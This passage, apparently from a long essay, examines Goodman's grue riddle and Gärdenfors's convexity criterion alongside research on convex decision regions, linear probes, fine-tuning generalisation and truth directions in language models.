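The experiment is good evidence that some categories generalise more easily than others. The networks had no prior exposure to human colour words, so familiarity with those words cannot explain the result. But the networks received a colour space that people had designed to match human similarity judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would arrange colours this way by itself.

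### Grue on a chart of hue and time

Gärdenfors meant the criterion to solve Goodman's riddle. A chart can show hue on one axis and the time at which a thing is first examined on the other. Hues from 0 to 1 are green, hues from 1 to 2 are blue, and Goodman's moment t is time 0. Green fills a straight strip across all times, which is convex. Grue fills the green part of the chart before time 0 and the blue part afterwards. One grue emerald might have hue 0.2 and time −1, and another hue 1.2 and time 3. The point halfway between them has hue 0.7 and time 1, which makes it green and first examined after t. That point is not grue, so grue is not convex.

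This result depends on the axes. If we replace hue with a coordinate g that equals hue before time 0 but swaps the colours afterwards, by adding 1 to the hue of green things and subtracting 1 from the hue of blue ones, then grue becomes a straight strip from 0 to 1 at all times and green is broken in two. Goodman found the same symmetry between two vocabularies.

Milder changes to the axes, such as stretching, rotating or shifting the space, keep straight lines straight, so convex regions stay convex. Distance is less robust to stretching. In the cat and dog example, tripling the corner-colour axis made a nearest-neighbour learner sort pictures by corner colour instead of by animal. Convexity rules out some categories but does not rank the rest. It therefore cannot explain that reversal, because "dog" and "yellow corner" are both convex before and after the stretch.

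Gärdenfors raised the problem of the axes himself in 1990, worrying that people could pick whichever space made their favourite properties count as natural (quoted by Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025, in *Conceptual spaces*). He answers that people cannot choose their space freely, because successful and unsuccessful dealings with the world have shaped the one they have. This is close to Quine's appeal to evolution. It works better for hue than for the chart as a whole, since judgments of similarity between colours do not supply a time axis and the theorist has to add it.

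Scholz and Vosgerau argue that even in a fixed human space, Gärdenfors's criteria would identify concepts that are economical for a mind to use, which they call cognitive sparseness, but could not distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. The region for unicorns might meet the criteria as well as the region for horses does. The objection is compatible with convexity explaining which categories people find easy, but it counts against inferring that those categories are the right ones.

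### Are natural categories really convex?

Other critics doubt that natural categories are convex. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde (2017) argues that combining convex properties can produce non-convex regions and that convex regions can vary together in non-convex ways. He also holds that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions.

The argument from prototypes for convexity assumes ordinary straight-line distance. For dimensions that people judge separately, such as age and height, psychologists often use city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. With that distance, assigning items to the nearest prototype guarantees only *star-shaped* regions, which have a central point from which the straight line to every other member stays inside the region.

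City-block distance also changes which points lie "between" two others, so that they fill the whole rectangle with those two at opposite corners. If the category "child" includes a 2-year-old who is 85 cm tall and a 12-year-old who is 150 cm tall, convexity in this sense would require it to include a 2-year-old who is 150 cm tall. The region would then fail to capture the correlation between age and height, which is much of what makes the category useful for prediction. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) therefore replaces convex regions with star-shaped ones that have blurred edges.

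Gärdenfors replies that he offers convexity as an empirical hypothesis, not a theorem, so possible counterexamples only show that it has content. One such counterexample is that swans are white or black, and those colours do not form a convex region. He responds that shape, rather than colour, represents the concept of a swan. That may be right, but without an independent rule for which domains matter to a concept, the same response could protect the hypothesis from almost any counterexample. In *What are natural concepts*, Douven and Gärdenfors (2019) have since adopted a more demanding criterion, on which natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space.

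### Measuring convexity in networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, applied the hypothesis to neural networks. They draw on the philosopher Corina Strößner for a social reading of "natural", on which natural concepts are often ones that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction. They add their own suggestion that such concepts might also be projectible because independent physical mechanisms have effects that everyone can see, and so tend to get names. On the social reading, the labels in standard datasets are reasonable test cases, since most are everyday words.

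The group devised two scores and computed them for each class at each layer. For the *Euclidean score*, they took pairs of examples that the model assigns to the same class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations. They then fed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the model puts in that class.

The *graph score* allows for representations that may lie on a curved surface, which a straight line would leave. The group linked every example to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of examples between the ends of the path that belong to the class. If three of four such examples are in the class, the score is 0.75. The score is 1 if the two members are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them.

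A class can do well on one score and badly on the other. If its members form two separate clusters on the same side of a flat boundary, every straight line between members stays in the class, but the shortest path through neighbouring data points may cross a different class. In a crescent-shaped class, that path can stay inside the class while a straight line leaves it. The correlation between the two scores was 0.57 across the tested classes.

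At the last layer the Euclidean score is always 100%, whatever the network has learned. The final step computes a weighted sum for each class and chooses the class with the largest. If class k has the largest sum at two points, it also has the largest at every point between them, because each sum changes at a constant rate along the line. The same would hold for a network trained to answer "grue". The Euclidean score can therefore provide evidence only at earlier layers. The 100% score is guaranteed only for the labels the model assigns. If the model makes mistakes, the true members of a class need not form a convex region even at the last layer.

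Some convexity in earlier layers may come from the units that make up a network. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and a positive number on the other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves that units combining several such boundaries can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if its region is convex, apart from differences that have zero probability. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of boundaries. Halving the bound takes twice as many boundaries in 3 dimensions and 32 times as many in 11. Deep networks can also represent non-convex regions, because their later layers can join convex pieces into any shape.

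### Does convexity predict what a network learns?

Tětková and colleagues tested networks in five domains. They measured each class's convexity in a pretrained network, with labels from a linear probe on the last layer, and then fine-tuned the network on the same classes. They compared each class's convexity with its *recall* after fine-tuning, the share of its examples that the model labels correctly. The table gives the pretrained network's expected graph score under random labels, and the share of the variation in recall that a straight-line fit to the graph score accounts for. The second set of figures comes from the Nature Communications version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025).

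| Domain | Network | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Variation in recall accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 7.2% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet-V2 | 4 | 25.05% | 69.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9.15% | 0.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5.13% | 12.1% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 12.74% | 18.3% |

The random-label score is roughly one divided by the number of classes, so raw scores from different domains are not comparable. All scores for real labels were well above this baseline, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% in the pretrained network and 98.9% after fine-tuning.

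The link with recall is real but weak. The photographs are the most informative test because they have by far the most classes. Across the 1,000 classes, the 2025 version gives a correlation of 0.265 between the graph score, averaged over all layers, and accuracy after fine-tuning, so the score explains about 7% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was much less closely related to three estimates of intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe a class's points), with no correlation above 0.083.

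The highest and lowest figures in the table mean little. The figure for wrist movements comes from a line fitted to only four points. On the spoken digits, the fine-tuned network was 99.89% accurate, so there was hardly any variation in recall to predict. Pooling all five domains, with 50 of the photograph classes, gives 26.8%. But the number of classes affects the graph score, so some of this fit may reflect differences between domains rather than between classes.

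*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) reports that Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, thinks measuring convexity could help people judge how well a model will learn a particular task. The figures for photographs support a modest version of this claim. They don't show that convexity causes good recall, because a class whose members look alike would probably be both more convex and easier to recognise. Linear probes are another way to predict the results of fine-tuning.

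### Convexity and human categories

Convex groupings tend to resemble the ones people make. In a test also reported in the 2025 version, the group sorted 5,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes into clusters in 24 ways, without using the labels. After adjusting the graph score for the number of clusters, they found that a clustering's convexity correlated with its agreement with the human labels, at 0.91 on one standard measure and 0.63 on another.

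In a follow-up, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) found a less straightforward relationship between convexity and human judgments of similarity. They used data from a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. A network does the task by pairing the two images with the most similar representations and choosing the third. They compared six vision networks on this task and measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories, such as kinds of natural object that people had grouped together.

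They then adjusted each pretrained network's last layer to match the human choices better. Agreement with people rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and convexity by 3.1 points, though convexity fell in one of the six networks. The adjustment was a linear transformation plus a shift. If such a transformation can be undone, it keeps every convex region convex, so the gain probably reflects changes in which examples are neighbours, which affect the graph score.

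Fine-tuning raised convexity much more, by 26.9 points on average, but had no consistent effect on agreement with people, which rose by 10.0 points in one network and fell by 7.4 in another. Fine-tuning can therefore make human categories much more convex in a network while reducing its agreement with people about how similar those categories are.

Work on text has also found that classes can be orderly without being convex. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) used Mapper, a method that summarises the shape of a set of points as a network of overlapping clusters. Fine-tuning led more of the points within clusters to share a label, but each class remained spread over disconnected areas. This is compatible with the Euclidean result for the last layer, because several separate clusters can lie within one convex region. However, it suggests that the space between the clusters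 may be empty, in which case a high Euclidean score partly describes how the network would label points that no real text produces.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies Gärdenfors's idea more directly. It proposes that the vision model DINO represents concepts as convex regions built around extreme examples, or archetypes, which serve as prototypes. If so, a single direction would not fully describe a concept, because a direction has no boundary.

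### Beyond the known examples

Convexity guarantees membership only for points inside the convex hull of the known members. In the red-cornered training pictures, the corner-colour coordinate b is always 0, so their hull lies at b = 0 and every yellow-cornered picture is outside it. Emeralds first examined after t are likewise outside the hull of those examined earlier, because no later time lies between two earlier ones.

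The experiments on recall did not test a shift of this kind. For spoken digits, Tětková and colleagues held out a fifth of the speakers, and for wrist movements they held out 30 people. The test cases came from new people, but the digits and activities were the same as in training.

Outside the hull, convexity can still rule out candidates, as it rules out grue on the chart of hue and time, but it leaves others that are just as awkward. Suppose that every emerald so far has hue 0.5 and that people first examined them between times −10 and 0. A strip one unit of hue wide can slant across the chart, with its centre moving from 0.25 at time −10 to 0.75 at time 0 and continuing at the same rate. This strip is convex and contains all the observed emeralds. It coincides with green at time −5 and with blue at time 15.

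The region between two parallel lines is convex, so this gradual version of grue passes the convexity test that the sudden version fails. Choosing green over gradual grue requires a further preference, such as the one Aaronson and colleagues propose for hypotheses that depend on few features. Which hypotheses meet that description also depends on the choice of axes.

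## Categories that can be read off linearly

In its largest test, convexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in how well a network learned different classes. Linear probes have predicted fine-tuning much better, at least for facts in language models. A category is *linearly readable* from a layer if a probe trained on the representations of some items can tell which other items belong to the category. The test has to use other items because a probe with enough coordinates can fit any labels. In 16 dimensions, for example, a flat boundary can divide 17 points in all 131,072 possible ways, provided the points do not all lie on one flat surface, so perfect accuracy on those points would not show that the category is linearly readable.

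### Reading a fact and stating it

A model can output facts that a linear probe cannot read. In the cat and dog example, no linear probe can read the grue-like category from a and b, but a further layer of non-linear units could compute it from them, and the network could then output it correctly.

The name of a company's chief executive also seems hard to read off linearly. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues tried several linear methods of decoding it from the language model GPT-J's representation of the company. None matched the model's own answer more than 6% of the time, although the model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies when asked.

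A language model can also fail to use information that a linear probe can read from its representations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model picked the wrong candidate answer. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right answer on 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

The linear method in the work on company bosses has a longer history. In 2000, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed *linear relational embeddings*, which represent a relation such as "has the capital" as a linear map from one item's representation to another's. They hoped that such maps would generalise to facts outside the training data. Hernandez and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with the approximation

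o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the model's representation of the subject (say, France) at a middle layer, and o is the final-layer state from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W records how small changes in s change o, averaged over a few example subjects. The constant b represents what the examples have in common, and β scales the contribution of the particular subject. The approximation is *faithful* to the extent that it gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is true.

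Faithfulness varies widely between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father in OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They could predict much of the variation without using the relation at all, which suggests that it does not simply reflect some relations being more linear than others. They gave the model only the start of a sentence, such as "France is known for", and used a linear approximation to estimate which words its representation of France made likely. The higher the eventual answer ranked among those words, the more faithful the linear map tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

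So linear readability seems to depend largely on what is already prominent in the model's representation of a subject. The number of possible answers matters too. The map from first names to genders was more faithful than this prediction implied, presumably because there are only two answers, while the maps to fathers and mothers, with hundreds of possible answers, were less faithful.

### Turning continents into animals

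None of this shows that linear readability helps a model extend a category. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested that directly in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They call a fact *active* if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and *inert* in a particular task if the model can recall it but it doesn't support such generalisation there.

Mehri and Schütze start with a relation that the model already knows, such as the one from places to continents, which maps Paris and Munich to Europe and Tokyo to Asia. Each answer defines a category of subjects, here the places in one continent. They then replace each continent with a randomly chosen animal, for example Europe with "crab" and Asia with "zebra", so Paris now maps to "crab" and Tokyo to "zebra".

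They then fine-tune all the model's weights on some of the places, without mentioning continents or the relabelling. The prompts present each animal as the emblem of a place in an invented novel, so the model is not learning anything false about the real world. They then ask for the emblem of a held-out place, such as Munich, using wording that did not appear in training. If the model answers "crab", it has grouped Munich with Paris. The fine-tuning data doesn't specify this grouping, so the model has to rely on what it already represents about the two cities.

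Fine-tuning presents each fact 80 times, and every model learned its training facts perfectly. The models therefore differ only in how they extend what they have learned, which is the situation in Goodman's riddle. The experiment compares three quantities for each relation:

- *Generalization* is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the held-out subjects, when it must choose among the labels of the new relation.
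- *Recall* is the original model's accuracy on the original relation, again choosing among the possible answers. It measures how well the model can state the facts.
- *Pre-linearity* is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the original answers from the original model's representations, minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer.

All three accuracies give each answer equal weight, so a continent with many places counts no more than one with few. The probe never uses the held-out subjects. Mehri and Schütze divide the fine-tuning subjects into ten parts and test the probe on each part after fitting it to the other nine. They also choose the layer to probe without using the part under test.

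The experiment covered 11 language models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, each with at least five answers and 25 fine-tuning subjects. Besides continents, the relations included the city where a company has its headquarters and the official language of a town's country. The table gives the correlations with Generalization across the 70 relations, as ranges from the lowest of the 11 models to the highest.

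| Predictor | Held constant | Correlation with Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Pre-linearity | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Pre-linearity | Recall, number of answers, number of fine-tuning subjects, how common the subjects are in text | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Pre-linearity | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.90 means a straight-line fit accounts for 81% of the variation between relations. The random choices in the experiment made little difference. In the smallest model, three runs with different label assignments and training seeds gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other groups, such as artefacts or events, gave 0.91 to 0.93.

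Earlier evidence points in the same direction. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them to answer questions about the people. Accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe could read a person's attributes from the representation of their name alone. In work on competing cues, Lovering and colleagues (2021) could predict how much a feature would influence a fine-tuned model's decisions from how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on that result.

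Comparing Pre-linearity with Recall needs some care, because Pre-linearity is measured more like Generalization. Pre-linearity and Generalization both come from training a learner on a grouping with some subjects and testing it on others. For Pre-linearity the learner is a probe on a fixed representation, and for Generalization it is the whole model, starting from that representation. Recall involves no new learning, so it is a less natural predictor of a learning result. If fine-tuning stays close to the lazy regime, where the representation hardly changes, kernel theory suggests that the same groupings should be easy for both learners. A non-linear probe trained on the same subjects would help show how much of Pre-linearity's predictive power depends on flat boundaries.

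Recall also kept some predictive value after the adjustment for Pre-linearity, so being able to state a fact may still matter. The held-out places come from the same pool as the training places, so the correlations provide little evidence about out-of-distribution cases, apart from the small change in prompt wording.

### Which mistakes the models make

The correlations compare whole relations, and a relation could be easy for both the probe and the fine-tuned model for some unmeasured reason. The fine-tuned model's errors allow a more detailed test. If it gives Munich the emblem "zebra", which replaced Asia, it has put Munich with the Asian places. The test is whether the probe, which uses only the original model's representation, also ranked Asia high for Munich.

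Mehri and Schütze credited each of the 37,571 errors on held-out subjects to whichever explanations predicted the wrong answer, splitting the credit equally if several did. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received 21.5% of the credit, and the original model's top three received 11.5%.

Some matches would occur by coincidence, particularly if a fine-tuned model favours certain labels. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among its errors, which keeps the frequency of each label but breaks the link with individual subjects. The share of matches then fell to 8.8% for the probe and 7.3% for the original model's answers. The probe exceeded its baseline by 12.7 percentage points, and the original model's answers exceeded theirs by 4.2.

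This is the strongest evidence so far that geometry predicts both how often a model will make errors and which wrong category it will apply to an item. But geometry is far from a full account of the errors, since almost four-fifths of the credit went to other explanations or to none. The result also doesn't establish that the geometry caused the errors, because the probe and the fine-tuned model learned from the same subjects, and a Canadian town with a French name might mislead any learner trained mostly on towns in France.

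### Sixteen directions

The probe does not use the whole representation. Mehri and Schütze first find the 16 principal directions, the ones along which the subjects of a relation vary most. They then replace each representation h with 16 coordinates, where the coordinate for direction v is

z = v·(h − μ)/σ

μ is the average representation, and σ is the standard deviation of the subjects along v. Dividing by σ gives every coordinate the same spread, a step known as whitening.

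Pre-linearity therefore measures how readable a category is within the 16 directions of greatest variance. A probe with access to more directions might still be able to read a category that scores low. Whitening gives the 16 directions equal variance, so the sixteenth counts as much as the first. In kernel terms, this sets 16 eigenvalues to 1 and the rest to 0. The results fit a coarse version of spectral bias, in which groupings that lie mostly in the leading directions generalise better, but they cannot show whether the order of those 16 directions matters.

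The word order of the prompts is a smaller complication. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word can depend on the words before it. "Paris is located in" starts with the city, but the population prompt mentions the number of inhabitants before it names the town, so the representation the probe uses may already reflect the question. The prompts for the invented novel contain no such hint.

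### Two objections to probes

A probe may reach high accuracy by memorising labels rather than by using a property encoded in the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the matching *control task* gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that one cannot then tell whether the probe relied on the property of interest.

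In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to how control tasks provide them. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy on a control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words. This makes it a different kind of problem from the real task, as well as a more arbitrary one.

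Memorisation is unlikely to inflate Pre-linearity, because the probe is tested on subjects that don't appear in its training set. Training on the answer for Paris helps the probe with Munich only if the representation groups the two together. If each place had a random answer, the probe would do no better than the baseline on average, and Pre-linearity would be about zero.

The other objection is that a model may not use what a probe can read. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes can read properties that a model does not need for its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests the objection more directly. It breaks representations into features and ranks them twice, once by their importance to a probe and once by their effect on the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output substantially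 more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Mehri and Schütze answer part of this objection by measuring what the fine-tuned model does. Its answers, including many of its mistakes, follow what the probe could read before fine-tuning. But Mehri and Schütze did not test whether altering the 16 directions changes generalisation, so the model may rely on other structure correlated with them. Only causal tests that change the geometry itself can settle this.

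### Natural and arbitrary groupings

Every new relation in the experiment uses the same grouping as a relation the model already knows. The labels are arbitrary, but the groups are places in Europe, places in Asia and so on. The relations least like everyday categories divide towns into five bands by population, elevation, latitude or longitude, and even these put towns with similar values together. The experiment therefore shows that some familiar groupings carry over better than others, but it does not compare any of them with a grue-like grouping.

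No learner can beat chance on the unseen members of a random grouping, so random groupings are a poor comparison for generalisation, but one can still measure how hard they are to memorise. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 examples of each of many tasks. It memorised relations between word meanings, such as opposites, fastest, followed by facts about the world and then random word pairs, though it eventually learned all three perfectly. It also learned existing relations more easily than versions of them with permuted answers.

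Random labels also seem to require larger changes to the representation. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) reports that when image networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs, more random labels led to larger changes in their representations. But the networks had already learned the true labels of similar photographs, so the random labels were unfamiliar as well as disorderly, and either could explain the larger changes.

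When training pairs follow no rule, fine-tuning may mostly bring out knowledge already partly present in the model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions, with their code numbers. The model rarely produced the right code for a term outside the training set. It was more likely to do so if it could sometimes produce that code before fine-tuning, when its answers were sampled with high randomness.

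#### Calling a kayak a crow

A better rival category is arbitrary but still has right answers for new cases. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) constructed one from photographs in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected an image network to a language model through a small network and trained only that small network. The combined system learned to answer questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" for 1,216 specific categories. In the strictest version, no training picture had a broad label such as "bird". The system still detected birds in new pictures at better than chance rates, presumably because the language model had learned from text that crows are birds.

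Xu and colleagues then changed which pictures went with which words. In one version they shuffled the words within each broad category, so that "crow" went with pictures of penguins and "cardinal" with eagles. In the other they shuffled across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. In both versions there is a correct way to classify new pictures. If kayaks are "crows" and crows are birds, a new picture of a kayak should count as a "bird".

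The system extended "bird" about as well after the shuffle within categories as with the original labels, but far less well after the shuffle across them. Xu and colleagues measured how closely a category's pictures cluster by the average cosine similarity of their representations, which is 1 for representations that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. The average was 0.27 for the original categories and for the shuffle within them, and 0.12 for the shuffle across them. With the original labels, too, broad categories whose pictures clustered more closely generalised better. How well the language model could identify a category's members in text alone had no detectable effect on generalisation.

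As in the relabelling experiment, stating a fact mattered less than how the items were arranged in the representation. However, this experiment measured clustering rather than linear readability, and the shuffle changed both how closely the pictures clustered and what the connecting network had to learn. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues swapped the words of whole categories, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies. The average score was 51.5 after the swap and 57.5 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and chance was 34.7. A coherent group of pictures can apparently support the category "bird" even when none of the pictures show birds.

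#### Groupings without names

Groupings that people would not choose can also generalise well. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of image networks from scratch on the same labels but with different random starting weights, then measured how often the two networks agreed on new images. Agreement can be measured even for random labels, which have no right answers for new images. On CIFAR-10, agreement was close to the 50% chance rate for random labels and much higher for human categories such as animals.

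Atanov and colleagues then searched for other groupings with high agreement and found many, most of them quite unlike the human ones. Some seemed to depend on the colour of the background. They also built a grouping by hand that sorts images by how green a single pixel is. A network learned this rule and applied it to new images with 96% accuracy, though a person looking at examples would probably see no pattern.

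They also trained networks only on images where a human category and a discovered one agreed, then tested them only on images where the two disagreed. The networks tended to follow whichever grouping had the higher agreement score. For photographs of faces, accuracy at recognising blond hair fell from 94% with an ordinary split of the data to 42% with a split of this kind. The other grouping in this case came from the output of a network with random, untrained weights, so its advantage cannot have come from human words or earlier training, though it may reflect regularities in the pictures as well as the network's design.

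#### Before and after a date

A language model's representations can contain a category very like grue, which depends on when someone first examines a thing. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a small language model on facts about one set of people, then on similar facts about another. Only the order of training distinguished the two sets. Next, they used 12,800 of the aliases to train the model to report which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this last step, compared with 50% for guessing.

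In a version with six stages, linear probes distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50% when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the data from the start, used a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, or shuffled the probe's labels. Training had produced a time axis here, whereas a theorist had to supply the one in the chart of hue and time.

The leading principal directions showed no separation between the two stages, so a probe restricted to them might have missed the category. Low Pre-linearity therefore does not rule out generalisation if there are enough examples. The model had thousands of labelled aliases, whereas some of the relabelled relations had as few as 25 subjects. Kernel theory also predicts that a category outside the leading directions takes more examples to learn, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

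## Whether truth has one direction across subjects

Mehri and Schütze tested each probe on subjects from the same pool as its training subjects. A category can pass that test even if it has a different direction in each context. A stricter form of privilege requires one direction to mark the category in every context, so that a learner who finds it in one context can use it in the others. Truth is a natural test case because statements on any subject can be true or false. It is also useful in practice, because anyone detecting a language model's false statements will rarely have labelled examples of every kind.

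### Training in one context and testing in another

Two measures of this stricter privilege come from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) sort their data into *conditions*, each a particular combination of properties. *Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training data, averaged over every choice of which conditions to leave out. Ordinary testing holds out individual examples instead, so the classifier trains on every condition.

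The cat and dog pictures make four conditions. As before, the first coordinate is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second is 0 for red corners and 1 for yellow ones. A penalised probe trained to detect "dog" on the red-cornered pictures puts all its weight on the first coordinate, so it classifies both kinds of yellow-cornered picture correctly. If it is trained on the same pictures to detect "dog with a red corner or cat with a yellow one", it ends up with the same weights and gets both kinds of yellow-cornered picture wrong.

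The *parallelism score* uses only the positions of the points. Each condition inside the category is paired with one outside it, and an arrow is drawn between the two. The score is the average cosine of the angles between these arrows, or the highest such average if there are several ways to pair the conditions. For "dog", pairing by corner colour gives two arrows of (2, 0), so the score is 1. For the grue-like category, the same pairing gives arrows of (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The only other pairing also gives opposite arrows, so the score is −1.

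Now suppose that each of the four kinds of picture has its own coordinate, so that red-cornered cats are at (1, 0, 0, 0), red-cornered dogs at (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A linear probe trained on all four kinds can learn any way of dividing them, including cats versus dogs and the grue-like division. But a penalised probe trained only on the red-cornered pictures puts no weight on the last two coordinates, so it gives yellow-cornered cats and dogs the same score. The parallelism score is 0 because the direction from cat to dog in the red-cornered pictures is at right angles to the one in the yellow-cornered pictures.

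Parallel arrows do not guarantee good generalisation. If the yellow-cornered pictures all move 3 units along the first coordinate, the arrows for "dog" stay parallel, but a probe trained on the red-cornered pictures now calls every yellow-cornered picture a dog. Its accuracy on them is 50%, but the dogs still score higher than the cats, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a completely reversed one. Studies of truth usually report AUROC or subtract each dataset's average first. They therefore test whether a direction carries over, not whether the boundary between true and false does.

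Carrying over is a much stricter test than linear readability. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear classifier could read all 35 divisions almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report carried over significantly better than chance.

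The group found a similar gap in the brains of two monkeys. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, a classifier could tell with about 90% accuracy which of two sets of rules applied, yet cross-condition generalisation was at chance. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for the rule set fell significantly in all three brain areas studied, while ordinary decoding did not fall significantly in any. In two of the areas, however, both measures fell by similar amounts on average, and they differed in significance only because the estimates for ordinary decoding were less certain.

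### Truth and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an influential early case for a general truth direction. They studied the LLaMA-2 family of language models using simple, fixed-template statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

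A probe might achieve this by tracking how probable the text is, but probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets. Among negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", false statements are often more probable than true ones.

Negation caused more trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier probes, trained on plain statements, failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the representation of a statement as

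a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

The formula shows when a probe trained on plain statements will fail on negated ones. The vector from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so the dot product of the two vectors is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G is longer than t_P, a probe that uses the plain-statement vector as its weights also ranks negated statements correctly. If t_G and t_P are equally long, the two vectors are at right angles and the probe is no better than guessing on negated statements.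 If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

The polarity-sensitive direction marks a category with the same form as grue, "true if plain, false if negated". This category and "true" agree on every plain statement in the training data but conflict on negated ones. As with Goodman's green and grue, which category looks compound depends on which one a speaker starts from. In statements about cities, the polarity-sensitive category is simply "names a city and the country it is in". A speaker who starts from that category would have to define truth as "names a matching pair if plain, a mismatched pair if negated". Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a feature like "close association" might compete with truth in this way.

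Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from plain and negated statements on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction was highly accurate on both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive one was accurate on plain statements but scored close to 0% on negated ones. A classifier built from both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. They found the same two-direction structure in all four models they examined, but looked at only one layer of each.

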